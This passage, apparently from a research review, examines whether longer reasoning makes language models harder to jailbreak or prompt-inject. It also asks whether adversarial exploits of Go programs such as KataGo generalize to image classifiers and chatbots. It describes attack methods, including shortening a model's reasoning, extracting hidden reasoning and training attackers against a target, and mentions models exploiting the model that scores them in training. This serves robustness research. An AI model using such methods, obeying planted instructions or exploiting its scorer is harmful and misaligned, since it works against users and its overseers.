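| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Reasoning made the red-teamers' work harder, but even at the highest level they needed only about 23 attempts per success, about twice as many as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the differences among the middle three levels could easily be due to chance. The success rates of reused prompts make the highest level look slightly more robust than it is, because all the prompts reused there came from levels that were probably easier to attack.

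### Where longer reasoning didn't help

Some attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased. With very little reasoning, the attack failed because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction to multiply the correct answer by seven. A little more reasoning let the model follow the instruction, and further reasoning let it identify the instruction as one it shouldn't follow.

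Failures caused by ambiguous rules were more persistent. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each request. Those scores improved almost steadily as the model reasoned more. But when another language model could rewrite the harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort.

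The researchers attribute this to the grading. Many of the requests sought information with both harmless and harmful uses, and a rewritten request often no longer broke OpenAI's rules, but the grader still counted the answer as a success for the attacker. If they are right, the model applied its rules correctly, though an attacker could still have obtained useful information.

An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. One such attack worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. A monitor could flag it, since the reasoning would be unusually short. Most of the other attacks didn't shorten the reasoning, so shorter reasoning can't explain why they worked.

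At every effort level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. Another possible explanation is that difficult cases both take longer and are easier to attack.

What the model reasons about may therefore matter more than how long it reasons. *RAPO* (2026) found that reasoning models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused a jailbreak than when they complied. That share shrank as the attacks became more complex. Longer reasoning may even help an attacker who can steer it. Fortune (2025) reported a study in which such an attack succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning, 51% at natural lengths and at least 80% with extended reasoning.

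### When attackers can read the reasoning

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models from users. In July 2025 Wu and colleagues tested 12 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning anyone can read. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it off at the chosen length or prompting the model to continue until it reached that length.

When they judged only the final answers, the results resembled OpenAI's. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, compared with about 35% with the shortest. It also kept a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, compared with 60%. In both tests the prompt contained a clear rule for the model to apply. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, which are more ambiguous. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

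The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself. As its reasoning grew longer, R1-Qwen-14B went from passing about 90% of planted-instruction tests to passing less than 20%. It also revealed secrets in its reasoning much more often. Across the models, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

They explain this with a simple probability argument. Suppose each token of reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, whatever came before. The chance that this happens at least once in L tokens is then at least

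1 − (1 − p)^L

If each reasoning token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens, 10% over 1,000 and 80% over 16,000. A model can correct a mistake in its reasoning before it gives the final answer, but it can't take back a secret that the attacker has already read. Longer reasoning can therefore make the answer safer while making the visible reasoning more dangerous.

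But the risk per token needn't stay constant. A model that recognises an attack early may be much less likely to reveal anything afterwards, in which case the total risk would level off well below 100%.

How much the reversal matters depends on what the attacker wants. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to do something, so an instruction that appears only in the reasoning does little harm. The largest fall in robustness that Wu and colleagues report, which is for prompt injection, is therefore among the least worrying. A leaked password or a dangerous recipe, however, does harm even if it appears only in the reasoning.

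Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models use tools while they reason, so a mistake can have consequences before there is a final answer to check. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe tool calls when limited to 100 reasoning tokens, but made them in about 13% of tests when the limit was 8,000. People can also trick a model into revealing hidden reasoning. Contestants in a public competition did this at least 10 times with each of o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

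### Reasoning from a misread picture

Longer reasoning helped o1 much less when the attack was on an image. OpenAI took 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard and showed them to a version of o1 that can read images. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, an October 2025 paper, the model mislabelled 46% of them, and 39% with the most reasoning. Those figures include any pictures it would have mislabelled without an attack.

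The paper proposes that run-time compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. The model reasons from its initial interpretation of the input, so if that interpretation is badly wrong, further reasoning builds on the error. Adversarial training includes attacked images in the training data, which makes the model more likely to start from a roughly correct interpretation.

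One altered photograph showed an American coot, a black water bird. The researchers had three versions of LLaVA describe it, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose a label from each description alone. The version without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. The version with the most adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck. Claude chose the wrong bird from that description when it reasoned only a little, but chose correctly when it reasoned more.

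In a larger experiment, an attacker with full access to each model altered a picture until the model gave a false answer, for example that a football was a cube. The researchers added run-time compute by giving the model a sentence that correctly described the picture, repeated up to five times. They told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed across 12 combinations of picture and question.

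| Adversarial training | Limit on the change, ε | No sentence | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At the smaller limit, the attack failed to break the heavily trained model within 100 steps. At the larger limit, the extra text more than doubled the steps needed against that model and made little difference to the other two. The attacker succeeded only by making the ball actually look like a cube. The lightly trained model gained more at the smaller limit, where the pictures were closer to its training images, but 12 combinations are too few to measure that gain precisely.

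These results fit the hypothesis, but repeating a sentence that contains the right answer isn't much like reasoning. Most of the heavily trained model's gain came from including the sentence once, so the new information may have mattered more than the extra compute.

In a test closer to real reasoning, the researchers asked the same three models to describe each of the 200 pictures before labelling it. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 38% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% for the one with light training and from 62% to 73% for the one with heavy training. Only the last two gains were statistically significant at the researchers' chosen 1% level. The largest and smallest gains differ by just nine pictures, which is weak evidence that robust models benefit more. Size did not substitute for adversarial training, as two models with 72 and 90 billion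 parameters gained 5 points and half a point respectively.

InternVL 3.5, a model with about 20 billion parameters, was trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved its accuracy on the altered pictures only after the researchers had given its image encoder some adversarial training. In some versions, that training had already raised accuracy so much that longer reasoning added little. A model may therefore need some robustness before reasoning helps, but the most robust model won't always gain the most from it.

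### Newer reasoning models

Reasoning helps most clearly when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on requests whose purpose becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of information. When the requests were surrounded by long text, the model responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high added about 16 points but more than doubled the length of the reasoning. Without the surrounding text, the model responded safely 91% of the time at medium effort and 92% at high.

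The evidence on AI agents is mixed. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) found that reasoning generally made the language models running agents more secure, but made two of the smallest models less secure. Anthropic published its own comparison in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026. Each cell of the table gives the success rate of prompt injections with extended thinking, then without it. Anthropic's additional safeguards were off.

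| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 200 attempts | 70.0% / 87.5% | 10.0% / 17.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Computer use, 1 attempt | 41.8% / 19.0% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 17.8% / 20.0% |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 92.9% / 92.9% | 78.6% / 85.7% | 78.6% / 85.7% |
| Web browsing, 10 attempts | 54.2% / 49.4% | 18.8% / 16.2% | 2.1% / 2.8% |

Extended thinking helped in programming. But it made the two older models easier to attack while browsing, and in computer use it more than doubled the success rate of a single attack attempt against Sonnet 4.5. Some differences are tiny. The computer-use percentages after 200 attempts are all consistent with a test of only 14 goals, so the change from 85.7% to 78.6% probably means attackers achieved 11 goals instead of 12.

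In a separate set of attacks that had worked against several models, with 100 attempts, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic couldn't explain this because it had no access to the test scenarios or the model's answers. It didn't see the same pattern in its other prompt-injection tests of Opus 4.6. The next comparison in which attacks succeeded more often with thinking involved very few successes. VentureBeat reported that, with safeguards on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 while browsing succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and never without it.

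In the table, the choice of model usually matters more than whether it uses extended thinking. Opus 4.6 without extended thinking resisted attacks in programming and browsing far better than Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking.

### An attacker trained against a reasoning model

Most of these tests used attackers that hadn't been trained against the model they faced. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, used reinforcement learning to train one against GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker was an open model with 4 billion parameters that had access only to the target's responses. With the target at medium reasoning effort, 18.3% of the attacker's prompt injections worked, and in 45% of test cases at least one of ten attempts worked. Attackers trained with two earlier methods never succeeded against the same target.

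An outside group can therefore train an effective attacker against a GPT-5.6 model without a large attacking model of its own. GPT-Red had succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, but it was tested in different scenarios and had not trained against GPT-5.6.

Reasoning effort barely affected the attacker's success rate, which was 19.4% at low effort and 17.6% at high. High effort stopped fewer than one in ten of the attacks that would have worked at low effort. This benefit is smaller than one might expect if reasoning helps robust models most, since OpenAI had trained the target against prompt injection. One possible reason is that an attacker that learns from its successes will tend to find inputs the target handles badly, and these may be unlike the attacks the target was trained on.

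More search in Go also made the original adversary win less often, but it did not stop the attack, even when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much. Search and reasoning both depend on the judgement of the network that guides them. KataGo's search can miss a saving move if its network gives that move a low rating, and a language model that mistakes planted text for a genuine instruction can use its reasoning to work out how to follow it.

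In Go, a search that goes deep enough reaches the capture, which shows that the program was wrong. A language model has no such way to check whether an instruction is genuine, unless someone has given it a clear rule about whose instructions to follow.

Yin and colleagues didn't retrain their attacker for each level of reasoning effort, so an attacker trained against high effort might do better than 17.6%. In Go, KataGo's adversary learned to set deeper traps when it trained against deeper search.

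## Does a common pattern make it likelier that game exploits generalize?

In July 2024 Gleave said that if researchers couldn't fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there was little near-term prospect of patching similar ones, such as jailbreaks in ChatGPT. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported the remark along with two outside researchers' views on the Go results. Stephen Casper of MIT considered the results some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign thought they left it unclear how to build AI agents that people can trust. Zhang was more cautious about whether the results meant people would keep an advantage over AI, and said the main lesson was that researchers don't fully understand the systems they build.

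Gleave and Casper were both reasoning from a board game to other kinds of AI. "Game exploits generalize" can mean any of four things:

1. Other capable systems also have failures that an attacker can exploit.
2. Attackers can find those failures cheaply.
3. The failures survive attempts to defend against them.
4. One exploit works on many systems.

### The four claims in three domains

| Claim | Go | Image classifiers | Language models | How alike? |
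|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other capable systems have exploitable failures | KataGo and at least five other strong programs lose to the cyclic attack | Ordinary classifiers fail on almost every attacked picture, and the most robust still fail on many | The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025 | Closely |
| Failures are cheap to find | Hundreds or thousands of GPU-days, but less compute than training KataGo took | A short automated search for each picture | Minutes to many hours of expert work, depending on the safeguards | Only partly |
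| Failures survive defence | Training stops the known attack, but a retrained adversary wins again | Training protects many pictures from changes within the limit, but works less well against other kinds of change | Adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences, but some commercial models have become much harder to break | Partly |
| One exploit works on many systems | One idea beats half a dozen programs | Pictures altered to fool one network often fool others | Prompts that beat the more robust agents tended to beat the others too | Closely within each domain, but not between domains |

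The best-supported claim is that other capable systems have exploitable failures, but it is also the easiest to support, because one failure that somebody can find is enough. David Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and the same distinction applies to any system that performs well on most inputs.

The effort needed to find an exploit varies much more across domains. Gleave has said that the team nearly missed the cyclic attack. After patching KataGo against the passing trick, they doubted that their method could still beat it and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because some of their processors were idle, and a few days later the adversary began to win. Attacks on an ordinary image classifier, by contrast, succeed almost at once. The domains are more alike once somebody has found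 an exploit, since a good Go player can learn the cyclic attack and anyone can copy a jailbreak.

Exploits work across systems of the same kind. The original adversary rarely beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, but its low win rates understate how much they share KataGo's weakness. Commenting on the February 2023 article *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu described testing both programs and a third, MiniGo, by hand. All three badly misjudged positions with rings. Wu thought the adversary did worse against them mainly because it had trained only against KataGo.

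*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) treats this kind of transfer between image models as a clue to why the attacks work. If the same altered picture fools several networks, the attack probably exploits something they share in their data or learning process. Some attack methods, such as gradient search, work on both pictures and text, but the exploits themselves don't carry over from Go because a ring of stones has no counterpart in a photograph or a prompt.

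### Which likenesses are informative

In all three domains, defences that stop a fixed attack can fail against an adaptive one. This follows partly from the definitions, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the fixed attack and so should never do worse by adapting. Similarly, fixing one bug in ordinary software doesn't stop attackers from finding another.

The size of the gap is more informative, and it differs between domains. In Go and in many tests of language models, attacks that had almost stopped working succeeded about half the time or more once the attacker adapted. Image classifiers hold up better, since a model trained against one gradient attack usually scores only about a point lower under AutoAttack when both attacks stay within the same limit. Adversarial training therefore carries over quite well between attack methods when a strict limit defines what the attacker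 may change.

More strikingly, defences carry over poorly to variations on an attack. A person who understands the ring trick can save a ring of any size. Tseng and colleagues stress that even after training on many examples in which the result depended on this concept, KataGo failed to learn it, though amateurs pick it up easily. An image classifier that had learned to ignore patterns of coloured shapes failed when the colours changed. Language models trained on gibberish at the end of a prompt had no protection against gibberish at the start. In each case, the network learned something narrower than a person would have learned from the same examples.

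### Where the comparison breaks down

Each adversarial example used in training protects larger language models more than smaller ones, but no comparable trend is known in Go. The only comparison of sizes there, between three KataGo networks, found no clear advantage for the larger ones, and it tested them only against a fixed adversary.

Go networks may be too small to show the trend. KataGo's have tens of millions of parameters, while even small chatbots have billions. In a 2023 online discussion of the Go results, one participant mentioned a theory that fitting data smoothly, so that small changes to the input have only small effects, takes far more parameters than just fitting it. The participant roughly estimated that Go programs might need about a thousand times more parameters to lose most of their weaknesses. This assumed that Go is about as hard to learn as ImageNet, which is little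 more than a guess. But if the estimate is roughly right, we can infer little about much larger models from failures in Go.

The right answer is also clearer in Go than in jailbreaking. Some apparent jailbreaks result from vague rules or bad grading, and counting them makes the domains look more alike than they are. Prompt injection is a fairer comparison with Go because the attacker usually has a definite goal.

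Attackers also have different access to Go programs and chatbots. Wang and colleagues' adversary could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as necessary, but a company can update its chatbot, add filters or close an attacker's account. A chatbot can also refuse a suspicious request, while a Go program has to keep playing and a classifier has to choose a label. Go is simpler than conversation, but its defenders have fewer options, which weakens Gleave's argument that a problem nobody can fix in Go will be at least as hard to fix in chatbots.

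### How much three failures should count

The pattern could have either of two explanations. One is a shared cause, something in the way people build capable AI systems that leaves cheap exploits in nearly all of them. The other is a set of local causes, each particular to one domain and possibly absent from the next system. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(failures | shared cause) / P(failures | local causes)

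The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that the two explanations start out equally likely, and that each system has a 90% chance of being easy to exploit if the cause is shared and a 50% chance if the causes are local. Before anyone tests a system, the chance that it is easy to exploit is therefore 70%.

One failure multiplies the odds of a shared cause by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Three independent failures multiply them by 1.8³, or about 5.8, which raises the probability of a shared cause from 50% to 85%.

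But these failures aren't independent. All three kinds of system are neural networks, and most of the Go programs and many of the image classifiers are convolutional networks. In the extreme case, the three failures count as only one observation.

Researchers also study some systems because they are known to fail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a domain attracted attention only because somebody had already found a failure there. In that case, we would see a failure whether causes are shared or local, so it adds no evidence. The probability of seeing a failure becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% with a shared cause and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% with local causes. Each failure now multiplies the odds of a shared cause by only 1.09.

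| How the three failures count | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a shared cause | Chance that the next system is exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| As three independent observations | 5.8 | 85% | 84% |
| As one observation | 1.8 | 64% | 76% |
| As three observations, with 80% selection | 1.3 | 56% | 73% |
| As one observation, with 80% selection | 1.1 | 52% | 71% |

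Go systems, image classifiers and language models are all neural networks, so their failures are only weak evidence about every possible kind of capable system. They are better evidence about another neural network, because it will share whatever these three have in common.

Selection is a smaller problem for Go than for the other two domains. According to Tseng and colleagues, Gleave and others had earlier beaten simulated humanoid players, but those players performed worse than people, so it was unclear whether they were vulnerable only because they weren't very capable. The researchers then chose KataGo because it was superhuman. Gleave recalls that about half the people who commented on the plan thought the team was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, and the other half thought it obviously existed.

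With 20% selection for Go and 80% for the other two domains, the Go evidence alone multiplies the odds by 1.53, and the evidence from the other two together multiplies them by 1.19. Go still has some selection because, if the team had cancelled the training run, they might never have published a paper on how well KataGo withstood attack.

The result also depends on how likely a failure would be without a shared cause. If local causes alone gave each system an 80% chance of being exploitable, three independent failures would multiply the odds of a shared cause by only 1.4. People who already thought the weakness in Go was obvious therefore had little reason to change their minds about its cause. A better test is to remove a suspected local cause and see whether the system still fails.

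### Convolution, self-play and rare positions

*Adversarial policies in Go* considers it more likely that the Go programs have the same weakness because of a shared property than that each has it for a different reason. In the February 2023 discussion, David Wu suggested that the cause was convolution combined with a lack of relevant data. To avoid counting the same empty points twice around a ring, the network would have to track which ones it had already counted, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity.

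Wu estimated that the simpler rule works in more than 99.9% of games, because large rings in danger are rare. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data were the main reasons for the weakness, but had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that had the same weakness, so the weakness doesn't depend on convolution. They conclude that the cause is either the self-play method that KataGo took from DeepMind's AlphaZero or deep learning more generally. A flaw in self-play would give little reason to expect similar failures in chatbots, which learn mainly from text, but a flaw in deep learning would give a much stronger reason.

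An experiment designed for another purpose helps to separate these possibilities. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. One was purely convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer blocks. Each played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

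A network can therefore misjudge rings without any self-play, which weakens the case that self-play is the whole explanation. But both networks were much weaker than the best KataGo networks, and because the ring was already on the board, the games don't show whether the adversary could have led either network to build one. The adversary also hadn't trained against the mixed network, so the drop to 24% may overstate how much that network's design helps.

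Scarce data could explain the weakness in both kinds of training. Dangerous large rings are rare in human games too, and Wu noted that when one appears in a top professional game, it usually makes the Go news.

This explanation might also apply outside Go. If two rules give the same answer on nearly all the training data, they score almost equally well in training, and a network may learn the easier one even if it is wrong in rare cases. An attacker can then search for those cases. This description fits image classifiers that rely on faint patterns, and also the language models that Howe and colleagues studied, where nearly identical copies of a model differed greatly in how easy they were to attack. But the explanation is so broad that it could account for almost any failure, and it doesn't predict how much effort an attack will take.

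Adversarial training helps somewhat in all three domains, but this isn't good evidence of a shared cause. Adding examples of a mistake to the training data should help a network avoid it, whatever caused the mistake.

### Superposition

Superposition is a more specific candidate for a shared cause. It occurs when a network represents more concepts, called features, than it has dimensions. Each feature has a direction inside the network, and with too few dimensions the directions can't all be at right angles. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

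a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over every other feature i

where a_i is how active feature i is and v_i is its direction. The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them so that their effects add up.

In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that had 100 features but only 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, indirect measurements suggested that adversarial training had reduced superposition too. But Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they couldn't test whether it caused the vulnerability.

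Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gave a toy network enough dimensions to avoid superposition, and all 1,000 of their attacks on it failed. They also propose that attacks transfer between networks that arrange features similarly. When the features in the training data were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When relationships in the data pushed the networks towards nearly the same arrangement, attacks transferred 98% of the time. Attacks on real image classifiers also showed the predicted pattern, especially when the researchers forced the classifier to use very few dimensions just before its final layer.

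If this explanation is right, a shared cause needn't produce shared exploits. Go programs trained on similar games would have similar weaknesses, and so would classifiers trained on similar pictures, but an exploit in one domain wouldn't suggest what to try in another. That fits the findings on transfer, but neither study tested Go programs or chatbots, and Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. KataGo's mistake about rings also looks more like a faulty counting rule than an accumulation of small interferences.

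In late 2026 several researchers questioned how much superposition real networks contain. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that people can concisely describe what neurons do and predict their behaviour. One of the colleagues, Owen Lewis, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

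*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, reports that larger language models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. This debate is mainly about how to understand networks, and its consequences for robustness are unclear.

Superposition could also be rare in neurons but common elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, which carries information between a transformer's layers. The experiments by Stevinson and colleagues concern the final layer, which produces the network's answer. They point out that Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 possible output tokens but only 4,096 dimensions to distinguish them, so interference is possible there even if every neuron has one clear function. For now, superposition is a plausible contributor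 to the weakness of image classifiers, but the idea is untested for Go programs and chatbots.

### The 2023 debate and what happened next

When Gleave and colleagues described the Go results online in July 2023, readers disagreed about their importance. Gleave wrote that the experiments had lowered an earlier estimate of how much scale improves robustness. One commenter called the attack "a curiosity at best", arguing that it exploited a weakness in one type of network that new training would almost certainly remove.

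Another commenter replied that fixing this weakness wouldn't show that it was the last one, and doubted that the sceptic would accept 1,000-to-1 odds against someone finding new weaknesses after 50 researcher-years. The commenter added that in 2015 many people would have predicted that such attacks would never work against vastly superhuman Go programs, and said that anyone who expected training to solve the problem should say which systems would be free of it, and when. The sceptic then limited the claim to the ring weakness and named no systems.

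So far the evidence mostly favours the reply. A third participant, who had suspected convolution, admitted being wrong once the transformer proved vulnerable too. The same person had compared training KataGo against rings to squeezing a balloon. That prediction was more accurate, since adversaries kept finding new versions of the ring. Within about a year of the debate, Tseng and four colleagues also found the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring.

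The attack also beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. In the February 2023 discussion, the researchers pointed to those wins, and a commenter withdrew the suggestion that the attack didn't work on other Go programs. But some shared weaknesses do go away. The researchers mentioned that programs had once widely struggled with a complicated opening sequence and with the ladder, a chase that zigzags across the board. Developers have added countermeasures, and neither weakness is now enough to beat top programs consistently.

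The July discussion also covered the risk that a model in training will exploit the model that scores it. One participant argued that this only increases the need for human feedback, because people can correct each exploit as it appears. Gleave mostly agreed about the usual way of training chatbots, but was more worried about tasks too complex for people to judge, where they couldn't correct the exploits.

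Gleave's lower estimate of the benefits of scale has held up for model size alone, since larger language models were more robust only in some tests. Later work that Gleave co-wrote found more encouraging results from combining size with adversarial training. The 2024 prediction about jailbreaks was partly right, because developers haven't eliminated them, but an expert now needs hours instead of minutes to break some of the best-protected models. The failure to fix Go programs was therefore a poor guide to how much harder developers could make chatbots to jailbreak.

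Image classifiers with certified robustness are still the only answer to the challenge to name systems that won't fail, and the guarantee covers only some images and only changes within a small limit.
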